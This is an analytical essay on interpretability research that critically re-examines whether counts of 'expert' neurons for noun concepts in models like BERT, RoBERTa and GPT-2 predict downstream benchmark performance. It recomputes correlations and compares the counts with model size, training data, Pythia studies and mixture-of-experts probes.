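### Where the experts sit

If most sense experts are word detectors, they should be common in early layers, where a token's identity is still easy to read. Homograph experts should appear later, after attention has brought in some context.

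The 2020 study fits both predictions. Suau and colleagues found more sense concepts in shallow layers than in deep ones, using an AP threshold of 0.95 because 0.997 left too few concepts to plot. The decline with depth was steeper in GPT2-L than in RoBERTa-L. Homographs were spread across the layers, with few in the first blocks. Within the blocks of GPT2-L, the B layers, which expand the vector inside the MLP, had about 3.5 times as many concepts as the A layers, which feed attention. Suau and colleagues read the overall pattern as a property of generative models, noting that image generators also accumulate concepts early. Word detection explains that pattern at least as well, and also explains why the homographs behave differently.

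Fedzechkina and colleagues found that which layers of Pythia-12B have the most MLP experts depends on the threshold. If an expert needs an AP of only 0.5, the number generally rises with depth. At 0.9, there are more in the earlier layers, as in the 2020 study. They connect the deeper experts with higher-level semantic knowledge. However, an AP of 0.5 is a lenient standard, and their negative examples were sentences written for other concepts, so a neuron that detects only the word could still score well. The strict threshold plausibly favours units tied to the word, while the loose one admits many that respond to the general subject. Alternatively, early layers might give cleaner signals of any kind, while later ones spread the same information over more units.

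A unit early in the network can still be interesting. "Elevator" has one common meaning, so a detector of the word is in practice a detector of the thing. Homographs test whether a unit can separate two meanings of one word, but not whether it responds to the same meaning in different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". Every positive sentence in OneSec contains the keyword, so the AP scores don't show whether a unit responds to synonyms.

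### Patterns that disappear in other text

A neuron's apparent meaning may also depend on the collection of sentences used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) passed sentences from several sources through BERT and looked at those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

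The same was true of other neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets, against 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But sets chosen by random directions in the same space, each a mixture of all the neurons, had patterns 82 percent of the time, so the neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them.

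Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest two main causes besides annotators' errors. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's representation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. Similar sentences also lie close together, so those furthest along a direction tend to have something in common.

The expert search is better protected against this in one respect, because it starts from a concept and checks it against labelled negatives, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues started from a neuron and let people guess its concept. They also studied the final output of BERT's residual stream, where one would not expect concepts to line up with single units. But OneSec contains only Wikipedia sentences, so an AP of 0.99 on it measures how well a unit sorts those sentences, and the same unit might have a different best concept in novels or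 on Quora.

The neurons with the most reliable labels may be word detectors, which represent the least. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting a particular next token are less prone to the illusion, because the link to the token should hold in any context. The examples that most activated the neurons it studied came from at least two kinds of text.

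Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two other problems. They ranked neurons in a multilingual BERT for grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number, using data from nine languages. The usual way to judge a ranking is to train a probe on the top neurons and measure its accuracy. In some cases, one probe using a deliberately reversed ranking was more accurate than another probe using its own best ranking, so accuracy may reflect the probe more than the neurons. The expert search avoids this problem because it trains no probe.

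To explain some of those cases, however, they gave each word a random label and checked whether a probe could learn the labels, which it can do only by recognising the words. The probe that was usually more accurate was also better at this, so some of its success at grammar probably came from memorising words. The same control would suit expert units. One could group unrelated words at random, treat each group as a concept, and measure the best unit's AP.

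The second problem is that a neuron may carry information the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of top-ranked neurons and checked whether the model's predicted word changed grammatical form. A simple ranking by differences in average activation, which like AP scores each neuron separately, usually did worse than the other rankings at classification. Yet in most cases it was the best at finding neurons that changed the output in the intended way. So the neurons that are selective for a concept and the neurons the model uses overlap only partly, and a low AP doesn't prove that a neuron is irrelevant to a concept.

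### The case for meaning

In 2020, Suau and colleagues pointed out that GPT2-L's best unit has an average precision (AP) of 0.9885 for "one" as a number but 0.8779 for "one" as a single person or thing. They took this as a sign that meaning matters, and they could argue that a word detector should score the same on both. But a word detector would also score lower on the second sense if that sense had fewer positive sentences. Suppose a unit responds to "one" in every sense, and ten of 1,000 negative sentences contain the word. Its AP is about 0.99 with 1,000 positive sentences and about 0.91 with 100. Differences in the amount of data could therefore produce most of the gap.

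Suau and colleagues' better evidence comes from steering, which means holding a concept's top units at the values typical of that concept while the model writes. When GPT2-L continued "Once upon a time" with 50 units held for "lead" in the sense of an advantage in a race, it wrote about someone who always started at the front and later rose to the podium. With 100 units held for the metal, it wrote about nickel, zinc and copper. The word "lead" appears in neither text, and the researchers concluded in 2022 that the effect depends on meaning rather than a keyword. Similarly, holding 60 units for "elevator" produced a passage about levitation and being dropped back to the ground, with no elevator in it.

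Word detectors alone would be unlikely to do this. But there are few examples, and "lead" is a favourable one because it is among the ten homographs that GPT2-L acquires. Other examples look much more like word detection. With 200 units for "bird", the text collapsed into "bird bird bird". With 100 units for one sense of "work", whose best AP was only 0.8508, the text contained long runs of "work".

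Steering also uses dozens of units at once, whereas the count of acquired concepts depends only on the single best one. The best unit could detect just a word while the next fifty include units for racing, winning and podiums. Suau and colleagues suggest that homographs may need a set of units instead of one. If so, the low homograph counts underestimate what the models represent.

The closest thing to a synonym test is a test across languages. Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish sentences to find the top 500 neurons for "earthquake", then held those neurons at their typical values. An early version of BLOOM then wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, while a much later version wrote about them mostly in English. We would not expect the English text if the neurons were tied only to the Spanish word. This is good evidence that groups of selective neurons in a well-trained model can represent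 a meaning, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked neuron does so on its own.

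## Does the number of concepts with an expert neuron track downstream performance?

Suau and colleagues reduce each model to one number, its concept expertise. This is the percentage of concepts for which at least one unit's average precision (AP) reaches a threshold γ:

X_γ = 100 × (concepts whose best unit has an AP of at least γ) / (concepts tested).

This measure counts the concepts that have at least one expert neuron. A model with one unit above the threshold for "bird" therefore scores the same on that concept as a model with fifty, and a single unit can count for several concepts.

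The combined measure counts sense concepts acquired at a threshold of 0.997 and homographs acquired at 0.985. RoBERTa-L acquires 197 sense concepts and 15 homographs, so its combined expertise is 212/1,641, or 12.92 percent. Sense concepts largely determine the total because so few homographs are acquired.

| Model | Concepts acquired, of 1,641 | Concept expertise (%) | GLUE score used in the 2020 study |
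|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Lm | 252 | 15.36 | – |
| RoBERTa-L | 212 | 12.92 | 88.5 |
| GPT2-L | 212 | 12.92 | – |
| XLM | 141 | 8.59 | 83.1 |
| BERT-L | 118 | 7.19 | 80.5 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 4.02 | 76.8 |
| GPT2-M | 58 | 3.53 | – |
| RoBERTa-B | 34 | 2.07 | – |
| BERT-B | 31 | 1.89 | 78.3 |
| GPT2-S | 28 | 1.71 | – |

Suau and colleagues measured expertise in all ten models, but the table has GLUE scores for only five, so the correlation with downstream performance is based on those five.

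### Choosing the threshold

Concept expertise depends heavily on γ. At 0.90, GPT2-L acquires 98 percent of the sense concepts, so a better model could score almost no higher. If γ is too close to 1, hardly any model acquires any concepts. Even small changes between these extremes matter. GPT2-L has roughly 200 sense concepts whose best unit scores between 0.994 and 0.997, so lowering the threshold by 0.003 would about double its count.

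Suau and colleagues computed expertise at many thresholds, correlated it with the models' published scores on each test, and kept the threshold, γ*, with the highest average squared correlation. They present this as a way to find out how accurate an expert must be to be informative about generalisation. It also means that the measure is tuned on the same scores it is supposed to predict.

### The reported correlations

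The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with another accounts for. At γ*, the average r² between expertise and downstream scores is 0.833. Replacing expertise with the model's number of parameters gives an average of 0.408, and replacing it with scores on the other tests gives 0.826. Suau and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring expertise predicts a test score slightly better than running another test.

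The 0.833 is the mean of 17 r² values: one for the overall GLUE score, fourteen for results on the datasets that come with GLUE, and two for the versions of SQuAD. All 17 can be recomputed from the published scores, and they do average 0.833. But they are far from independent, because the overall GLUE score is an average of results elsewhere in the list, several datasets appear twice with different metrics, and every value comes from the same few models. The highest r², 0.956, is for the small diagnostic set that the creators of GLUE did not expect to reflect general performance.

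The expertise measure's advantage over other tests is only 0.007, and Suau and colleagues tuned the measure to these scores, whereas nobody tuned the other tests to predict one another. It is safer to say that the measure and the other tests predict about equally well in this sample.

Expertise appears to have a much larger advantage over model size, mostly because of XLM. XLM has 667 million parameters, nearly twice as many as RoBERTa-L, but scores lower on GLUE. Removing it raises the r² between size and the overall GLUE score from 0.36 to 0.67, while the r² for expertise stays at 0.89. XLM has no SQuAD scores, and model size is the better predictor on both versions of SQuAD (0.899 against 0.850 on the first, and 0.961 against 0.937 on the second).

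### Recomputing the GLUE result

The overall GLUE score is a good one to check by hand. The five models average 6.92 percent expertise and a GLUE score of 81.44. For each model, take the difference from each average. The products of these paired differences add up to 74.13, the squared differences in expertise to 72.57 and the squared differences in score to 84.87. So

r² = 74.13² / (72.57 × 84.87) = 0.892.

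The best-fitting straight line is GLUE score = 74.4 + 1.02 × expertise. An extra percentage point of expertise, or about 16 more concepts, is associated with about one more GLUE point.

With only five data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from quite weak to nearly perfect. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). Here r = 0.944 and n = 5, so z is 1.78 and its standard deviation is 0.71. The 95 percent interval for z is 0.39 to 3.16, which corresponds to an r² between 0.14 and 0.99.

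Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent. RoBERTa is a retrained BERT and DistilBERT is a compressed one, so four of the five models belong to the same family. Nor can we conclude from it that expertise predicts performance better than size does. On the same five models, the interval for the correlation between size and GLUE score runs from −0.60 to 0.97.

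The result depends most on RoBERTa-L, which has both the highest expertise and the highest score. Without it, r² drops to 0.72, and a correlation that strong across four models would occur about 15 percent of the time even if expertise and score were unrelated. Removing any other single model leaves r² between 0.89 and 0.996.

The ranking supports the claim more strongly than one might expect from only five models. Ordering them by expertise puts nine of the ten pairs in the same order as downstream performance, with only BERT-B and DistilBERT reversed. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings would do as well or better. This would be respectable evidence of some relation if γ* had been fixed in advance.

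SQuAD 2.0 is much weaker evidence, since only BERT-B, BERT-L and RoBERTa-L have scores for it. With three data points, two unrelated variables would have an r² of 0.937 or higher about one time in six.

One of the three scores is also doubtful. Suau and colleagues list 85.81 for BERT-L, but the *RoBERTa* paper (2019) gives 81.8 for the same model on the development set, the labelled examples researchers use to check their work before the final test. If 81.8 is correct, the r² for expertise rises from 0.937 to 0.99, while the r² for model size falls from 0.961 to 0.74. The correction favours the claim, but a comparison that can change this much with one score is weak evidence for or against it.

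### A threshold fitted to the outcome

Choosing γ* to maximise the correlation makes the reported correlation too high on average, because some thresholds will match the scores better than others by luck and the search keeps the best match. It is hard to say how much this inflates 0.833. Expertise at one threshold is closely related to expertise at the next, so trying a hundred thresholds inflates the correlation less than trying a hundred unrelated measures would. But with only five models, a close fit can easily arise by chance.

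The homograph counts show that an r² of 0.9 from five models can mean very little. The counts range only from 15 to 17, and their correlation with the overall GLUE score is −0.96. Models with more homograph experts therefore do worse, which is the opposite of the claim. Squaring removes the sign, so someone looking for the highest r² would see an excellent fit, at 0.92. This pattern does not show that homograph experts are harmful, because it rests on differences of one or two concepts.

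Suau and colleagues checked the robustness of their threshold, γ*, by splitting the tasks rather than the models. This is a weak check, because models that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. The average r² of 0.826 between tasks suggests that a threshold that suits half of them for these five models will almost inevitably suit the other half. The main risk is that γ* suits only these particular models. Testing for that would require fixing the threshold and then trying it on models that were not used to choose it.

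### Scores from different kinds of test

Suau and colleagues took the downstream scores from the papers that introduced each model, and those papers tested their models in different ways.

BERT's scores come from the GLUE test set, which a central server marks against hidden labels. *BERT* (2018) describes them as results from a single model fine-tuned on one task at a time, and gives BERT-L's leaderboard score as 80.5. *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a later pretraining method, lists the same BERT-L test results task by task, but gives their average as 83.3 because it leaves out WNLI, a small task about what a pronoun refers to. The same model's average GLUE score can therefore differ by almost three points depending on which tasks are included.

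RoBERTa-L's 88.5 is also a test-set score, but it comes from ensembles, which combine the predictions of five to seven fine-tuned models per task. The researchers also adapted the method to some tasks. For WNLI they used reformatted data and a special training objective, and for QNLI, which is built from SQuAD questions, they ranked candidate answers against each other instead of classifying each one. *RoBERTa* notes that the QNLI result therefore can't be compared directly with BERT's. WNLI alone accounts for about 2.7 points of the 8.0-point gap between BERT-L and RoBERTa-L on the leaderboard.

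For three other tasks, the RoBERTa researchers started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, the GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa-Lm is the same kind of model, and the 2020 study lists it separately, with 40 more concepts than RoBERTa-L. The regression therefore pairs RoBERTa-L's expertise with scores that come partly from a different model.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, reported DistilBERT's development-set scores as the median of five runs, without ensembles. The 2020 study's figure of 86.9 for DistilBERT on SQuAD comes from a model that also learned, during fine-tuning, to imitate a BERT model already fine-tuned on SQuAD. Without that step, DistilBERT scored 85.8.

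RoBERTa-L's SQuAD results also mix development-set and test-set scores, with 94.6 on the development set of the first version and 89.8 on the test set of the second.

*On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) had warned about such comparisons in January of the same year. It argued that benchmark scores alone are not enough to rank models, because the models also differ in architecture, size, training data and computation. It also estimated how much ensembling contributes to the scores. XLNet, another model of the time, led BERT-L by 7.9 points on the leaderboard, where XLNet was an ensemble, but by only 3.4 points on the development set, where both were single models.

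Similarly, RoBERTa-L's lead over BERT-L shrinks from 8.0 points to 4.9 when both are single models tested on the same eight development sets. The GLUE correlation depends more on RoBERTa-L than on any other model, and RoBERTa-L's score also benefited most from the unequal comparison.

One inconsistency, however, weakens the evidence for the claim. The lowest of the 17 r² values, 0.40, is for one measure of performance on STS-B, which tests how well models judge the similarity of two sentences. The 2020 study lists DistilBERT's score on this measure as 90.7, higher than BERT-L's, while Sanh and colleagues report 86.9. The 90.7 may come from an earlier version of their paper. Using 86.9 raises the r² to 0.84.

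### The models left out of the regression

Three of the five models without scores in the regression are GPT-2 models. They were left out because Aßenmacher and Heumann could find no published GLUE, SQuAD or RACE results for GPT-2 (RACE is a set of questions from school reading exams). RoBERTa-B was also left out, but it did have published scores, and it is a good test case because it was not used to choose γ*.

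RoBERTa-B outperforms BERT-L on GLUE, although it has only 34 concepts with an expert neuron. If that number tracked performance, RoBERTa-B would perform about as well as BERT-B and well below BERT-L. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa base model* lists its scores on eight GLUE tasks, which average 86.35. The page calls them test results, but OpenI's *RoBERTa*, a copy of the project's own documentation, lists them as single-model scores on the development set. BERT-L averages 84.05 on the same tasks, so RoBERTa-B leads by 2.3 points, the same difference that Aßenmacher and Heumann report.

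For five of the ten models, papers report single-model results on the development sets of the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. These results are nearly comparable, though the metrics may differ slightly between papers.

| Model | Units | Concept expertise (%) | Average on eight GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 41,472 | 4.02 | 79.6 |
| BERT-B | 82,944 | 1.89 | 82.8 |
| RoBERTa-B | 82,944 | 2.07 | 86.4 |
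| BERT-L | 221,184 | 7.19 | 84.1 |
| RoBERTa-L | 221,184 | 12.92 | 88.9 |

The r² between expertise and the average score is 0.36 across all five models and 0.75 without RoBERTa-B. A line fitted to the other four models predicts a score of 80.7 for RoBERTa-B, which is 5.6 points too low, and the five models' scores span only 9.3 points. To lie on that line, RoBERTa-B would need expert neurons for about 166 concepts instead of 34.

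RoBERTa-B's published GLUE scores might be somewhat too high. In *Replicating RoBERTa-base GLUE results*, Hugging Face user marklee could not reproduce them on four of the eight tasks with the original settings. But a replication problem on a few small tasks can't explain all of RoBERTa-B's lead over BERT-L. RoBERTa-B also leads on each of the other four tasks, by between 0.5 and 1.6 points, and on both versions of SQuAD. *DeBERTa* (2020) gives it development-set scores of 91.5 on the first version and 83.7 on the second, compared with 90.9 and 81.8 for BERT-L in *RoBERTa*.

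The evidence from GPT-2 is more mixed. GPT2-S has the lowest expertise of the ten models, and the regression lines for individual tasks predict scores of 82.8 on MNLI and 89.1 on QNLI. *gpt2 classification*, a documentation page about merging fine-tuned models, lists 82.1 and 88.3 for GPT-2, both within a point of the predictions. On RTE, a smaller task of the same kind as MNLI, the predicted score is 61.4 and the listed score is 65.3. These predictions are reasonable, though a model near the bottom of the range is not a demanding test. DistilBERT has more than twice the expertise of GPT-2, but it scores nearly the same on MNLI and QNLI and lower on RTE.

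The claim fits GPT2-M less well. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021) compared GPT-2 and BERT models on the development sets of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, using several training methods. One was its own P-tuning, which learns a prompt as embeddings instead of words. With P-tuning, GPT2-M beat the best BERT-L result on four of seven tasks and did about as well on two others, although BERT-L has twice GPT2-M's concept expertise. GPT2-S beat the best BERT-B result on six of the seven tasks, although the two models have almost the same expertise.

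These results reflect the training method as much as the models. The paper argued against a common view that models like BERT, which read in both directions, are always better at language understanding than left-to-right models like GPT-2. If a new adaptation method can reverse that order, a downstream score depends on more than the pretrained model. A pretrained model's expert count is fixed, so it can at best predict performance under one adaptation method.

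A GLUE score for GPT2-L would be especially informative. GPT2-L has acquired the same number of concepts as RoBERTa-L, so the regression predicts an overall score of 87.6, far above BERT-L's. If GPT2-L scored near BERT-L after standard fine-tuning, expertise could not be a general scale for comparing models of different types.

### Models with equally many units

A model with more units has more chances for one of them to pass the threshold. Comparing models with the same number of units avoids this problem.

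BERT-L and RoBERTa-L are the closely matched pair that best supports the claim that models with more acquired concepts perform better downstream. Both have 221,184 units, the same architecture and nearly the same training objective. RoBERTa-L has acquired 212 concepts and BERT-L 118, so the number of acquired concepts depends on more than the number of units. RoBERTa-L also performs better on every test in the 2020 study.

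RoBERTa was trained differently from BERT, and any of the changes could have raised expertise and performance separately. The RoBERTa researchers used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 13, used larger batches, and dropped one of BERT's two training tasks. They found that performance improved with the new training procedure alone, again with more data, and further with longer training. Measuring expertise at each of those stages could help find the cause, but the 2020 study includes only the final model.

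BERT-B and RoBERTa-B also have the same number of units, 82,944 each, and differ in much the same ways as the larger pair. If better training improved performance by creating experts for more concepts, RoBERTa-B should have experts for noticeably more concepts than BERT-B. It has experts for only 3 more, while RoBERTa-L has experts for 94 more than BERT-L. Yet performance on the eight tasks improves by a similar amount, 3.6 points for the smaller pair and 4.9 for the larger. Most of the benefit of better training can evidently appear without a noticeable rise in the number of concepts with an expert neuron.

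One possible explanation is that the smaller models have too few units to dedicate one to each of many concepts, so they store what they learn across several units, which a measure of single units doesn't capture. GPT2-S, which has the same number of blocks and the same width as BERT-B, fits this pattern, with expert neurons for 28 concepts. DistilBERT doesn't fit, because it has half the units of BERT-B but more than twice as many concepts with an expert neuron.

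DistilBERT is the clearest exception within the original regression. Sanh and colleagues built it by copying every second layer of BERT-B, then training the smaller network on the same text to reproduce BERT-B's predictions. DistilBERT has acquired 66 concepts and BERT-B only 31, yet DistilBERT's GLUE score in the 2020 study is 1.5 points lower. When Sanh and colleagues tested both models themselves, the gap was 2.5 points (77.0 against 79.5), so the mixed scores made the exception look smaller than it is.

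Suau and colleagues claim only a correlation, which allows exceptions, but they also propose using expertise to rank models without fine-tuning them. Someone who chose a small model this way would pick DistilBERT over BERT-B and RoBERTa-B, even though it performs worst of the three. The measure seems better at separating the strongest large models from the rest than at choosing among small ones.

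RoBERTa-Lm offers some support for a link, within one model, between the number of acquired concepts and downstream performance. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-L on MNLI raised the number of acquired concepts from 212 to 252, and the RoBERTa researchers found that a model fine-tuned on MNLI was a better starting point for RTE, STS-B and a paraphrase recognition task. But MNLI teaches a model to compare sentences, which all three tasks require, so the improvement can be explained without referring to nouns with expert units.

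Suau and colleagues did not repeat the correlation or use concept expertise or γ* in their 2022 paper on steering. They had no need to rank models in a paper about controlling text, so the omission is not a retraction, but it means their later work added no new models to the regression.

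## Does the relation hold in other models and against simpler predictors?

There appears to be no published replication of the 2020 correlation. Later studies have used the search for expert units mostly to steer text or to study how models represent concepts, and have not examined its link with downstream performance. Fedzechkina and colleagues, for example, cite the 2020 paper on where experts sit in a network but don't revisit its main result. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, 2026), the journal version of that work, reports that expert-based representations are stable across models and datasets. This supports the search method but not the correlation, since a model that performs poorly could also have a stable set of experts.

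The remaining evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns whether larger models have more selective neurons, and some comes from comparing concept expertise with simpler predictors on published scores.

### Expert units in three sizes of Pythia

The Pythia language models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so comparing them avoids one weakness of the 2020 regression, where the models differed in training data as well as in size. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the versions with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each concept, they counted the units whose average precision (AP) reached a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

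The larger models had more experts per concept, even as a share of all their units. Raising the threshold reduced the number of experts in every model, but more steeply in the smaller ones. At high thresholds, the smaller models had so few experts left that many pairs of concepts had none in common.

Dividing by the number of units matters a lot here. By the 2020 study's definition of a unit, the smallest of the three models has 27,648 units and the largest has 1,658,880, 60 times as many. Suppose that in both models one unit in 100,000 passes the threshold for any given concept, and that units pass independently. The small model would then have an expert for about 24 percent of concepts and the large one for practically all. Concept expertise, which depends only on whether at least one unit passes, can therefore rise steeply with size even if the units are no more selective. The scaled counts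 from Pythia show that the share of selective units rises too.

The three GPT-2 models in the 2020 study show a less regular pattern. From GPT2-S to GPT2-M, the number of units grows by a factor of 2.7, but the number of acquired concepts only doubles, from 28 to 58. From GPT2-M to GPT2-L, the number of units grows by a factor of 1.9 and the number of acquired concepts by a factor of 3.7, to 212.

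The Pythia study is much less informative about performance. Mean accuracy across eight benchmarks was 0.27 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.28 for the 1-billion model and 0.32 for the 12-billion model, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The 1-billion model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest model and more experts for each concept, but its accuracy is barely higher. The 12-billion model's accuracy is 0.04 higher again, which is about 1.8 standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent.

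These averages are also suspiciously low. Three of the benchmarks offer two answers and most of the others offer four, so random guessing would average about 0.31. If the figures are plain accuracies, two of the models score below that and the third barely above it. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that more specialised experts may ultimately help on downstream tasks, but scores this close to guessing can't support or refute the idea.

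The thresholds also make it harder to read the study as a replication. The Pythia counts use thresholds no higher than 0.9. In the 2020 study, almost every sense concept already had an expert in RoBERTa-L at 0.90, and the threshold that best matched downstream scores was 0.997.

### When the experts settle

Fedzechkina and colleagues also followed the experts through training, using seven saved versions of each model from step 1 to step 143,000. For each concept, they measured the overlap between the expert sets of consecutive versions. The overlap was low before step 36,000 and grew from then on. The higher the AP threshold, the longer the sets took to settle, so the most selective units seem to be among the last things to stabilise during training.

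They interpret the low early overlap as a sign that the model has not yet acquired semantic knowledge, but their other results make this doubtful. By about step 4,000, related concepts already shared experts in a stable, hierarchical pattern, with "dog" and "cat" sharing some of the units for "animal". The model had apparently learned how concepts relate while the experts for each concept were still changing. The later stability may also be due to weight changes usually getting smaller towards the end of training.

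Comparing saved versions of one model from different points in training would test the 2020 claim more cleanly than comparing different models. The number of units and the training text would stay fixed, so neither could explain a link between acquired concepts and performance. Fedzechkina and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the end of training, so their data don't allow this test. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because almost all measures that improve during training will correlate with one another.

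### Sparse probes in seven sizes

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which classify a feature using at most k neurons, on seven Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They reduced k from 256 to 1 and took each model's best held-out F1 score over all layers. If a larger model needs fewer neurons to reach the same score, it represents the feature more sparsely.

On average, larger models did. But the average hides several patterns:

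| Kind of feature | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Representations became sparser |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Some of the simplest properties of the text | The smallest models were sparsest |

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the quantisation hypothesis, that models learn features roughly in order of how much each improves their predictions. Small models already have the common features, and larger ones add rarer ones. The other is neuron splitting. A small model may have a single neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and capitals used for shouting online. A probe for capital letters in general then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though that model has learned more.

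Splitting is a problem for concept expertise. Suppose a large model has one neuron for dining tables and another for operating tables. Neither neuron ranks all sentences about tables above the others, so the model's best AP for "table" may be lower than that of a smaller model with one general neuron. Whether a better model has more expert units would then depend on how finely the researchers divided their concepts.

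The 2020 concepts are nouns, and most of their experts could be word detectors. That makes the concepts more like compound words, which changed little with scale, than like facts about people. This similarity fits the finding that nearly all the sense concepts have a fairly good unit in RoBERTa-L, but it doesn't explain why the number of near-perfect units grows so much between GPT2-M and GPT2-L. F1 scores averaged over a collection of features are too coarse to show why.

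### Cleaner neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Model designers can also change how selective neurons are without making a model larger in the usual sense. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a block with many smaller MLPs and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Researchers call these small MLPs experts, but they are unrelated to expert units, so "modules" is a less confusing name. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 modules per layer and uses 8 for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active for any one token. A dense model uses its whole MLP for every token.

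Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They then trained k-sparse probes, with k between 1 and 64, on every layer of the dense models and every module of the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result for each concept.

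Mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models, especially when the probe used a single neuron. In these models, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while single-neuron probes did poorly in dense models. Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 modules for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, but still higher than the dense models paired with Mixtral. OLMoE also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many active parameters. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, more than raw capacity, makes neurons less polysemantic.

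The direction of this result is plausible, but the comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models in several ways. For example, OLMoE has 1,048,576 MLP neurons in total and OLMo-7B has 352,256, so the search for the best neuron covers about three times as many candidates in OLMoE.

The scoring also credits the neuron for selection done by the router. Herbst and colleagues tested each module only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Positive tokens sent elsewhere don't count as misses, so a neuron can score perfectly while responding to only a fraction of a concept's occurrences, whereas an expert unit in the 2020 sense has to rank all the positives above the negatives.

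Filtering can also change the base rate. If a share p of a module's tokens is positive, a probe that always predicts "positive" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half the tokens are positive and 0.95 when 90% are. A module that specialises in LaTeX could receive mostly positive tokens for a LaTeX concept and score well with a useless neuron. The method description mentions balancing the tokens before the filter but not after it.

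Chance could even explain part of the trend with sparser routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 modules, each of which receives about 310 of the 5,000 tokens on average, leaving about 80 for the held-out test. Mixtral has 256 modules, each with about 310 test tokens. If the researchers picked the best module by its held-out score, luck would inflate the Qwen3 score more. Reporting AP over all 5,000 tokens, with activation set to zero wherever the router skips a module, would remove most of these problems.

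Herbst and colleagues don't compare task scores, so their study can't show whether the cleaner neurons went with better performance. It does suggest that expert counts would be hard to compare across architectures. If routing alone raises the count, a mixture-of-experts model could score higher than a dense one on concept expertise without performing any better.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared the performance of very small networks trained to compress 100 artificial features and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 modules. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and networks with more modules packed fewer.

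Yet the dense network reconstructed its input more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap closed as the number of modules increased. In this setting, superposition was useful because it let the network keep more features, and giving each feature its own space at best matched its performance. Chaudhari and colleagues are more optimistic and see a chance to make models interpretable without making them worse. Both readings fit the data, but neither supports the idea that cleaner units indicate a better model.

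However, the paper calls features "monosemantic" if they don't interfere with each other, whether or not each one lines up with a single unit. This matches the single-unit meaning only in the network with 20 modules, where every module has exactly one hidden unit.

### The evidence from image models

Work on image models suggests something similar. The earlier *Network Dissection* found that widening a layer created many more concept detectors, while accuracy on the original task fell slightly. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) varied the number of modules in an image classifier. It intervened on each module and recorded how accuracy changed for each class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. As the number of modules rose from 32 to 1,024, the changes became concentrated on fewer classes.

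Modules were more specialised in models that had more of them. The measure is causal, which makes it stronger in one respect than a classification score, but it applies to whole modules rather than neurons. The paper acknowledges that the classes are an imperfect proxy for concepts. A module for fur, for example, would affect many kinds of animal and look polysemantic by this measure.

### Size, training text and a single test

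The 2020 study compared concept expertise with two other predictors, model size and scores on other tests, but both comparisons could be fairer. Increasing model size usually has diminishing returns, so the logarithm of the parameter count is a more natural predictor than the count itself. The five models with single-model scores on eight GLUE tasks are also a better basis for comparison than the five in the original regression, whose scores came from different kinds of test.

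| Predictor | r² with the GLUE scores used in 2020 | r² with the eight-task average |
|---|---|---|
| Concept expertise | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Parameters | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Logarithm of parameters | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Amount of training text | – | 0.72 |

Expertise is by far the best predictor in the first column and the worst in the second. The best predictor in the second column is the amount of training text, which has only two values, 13 gigabytes for BERT and DistilBERT and 160 for RoBERTa. It partly reflects everything else that changed in RoBERTa's training, but anyone can look it up without running the model. Combining it with the logarithm of model size gives an r² of 0.96, though a fit with three parameters will almost always describe five points well.

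With so few models, the order within the second column could easily be due to chance. The change between the columns is more informative. In the first column, expertise had a large lead on the scores that the researchers used to tune its threshold. It lost that lead in the second column, which excludes XLM, includes RoBERTa-B and uses more comparable scores.

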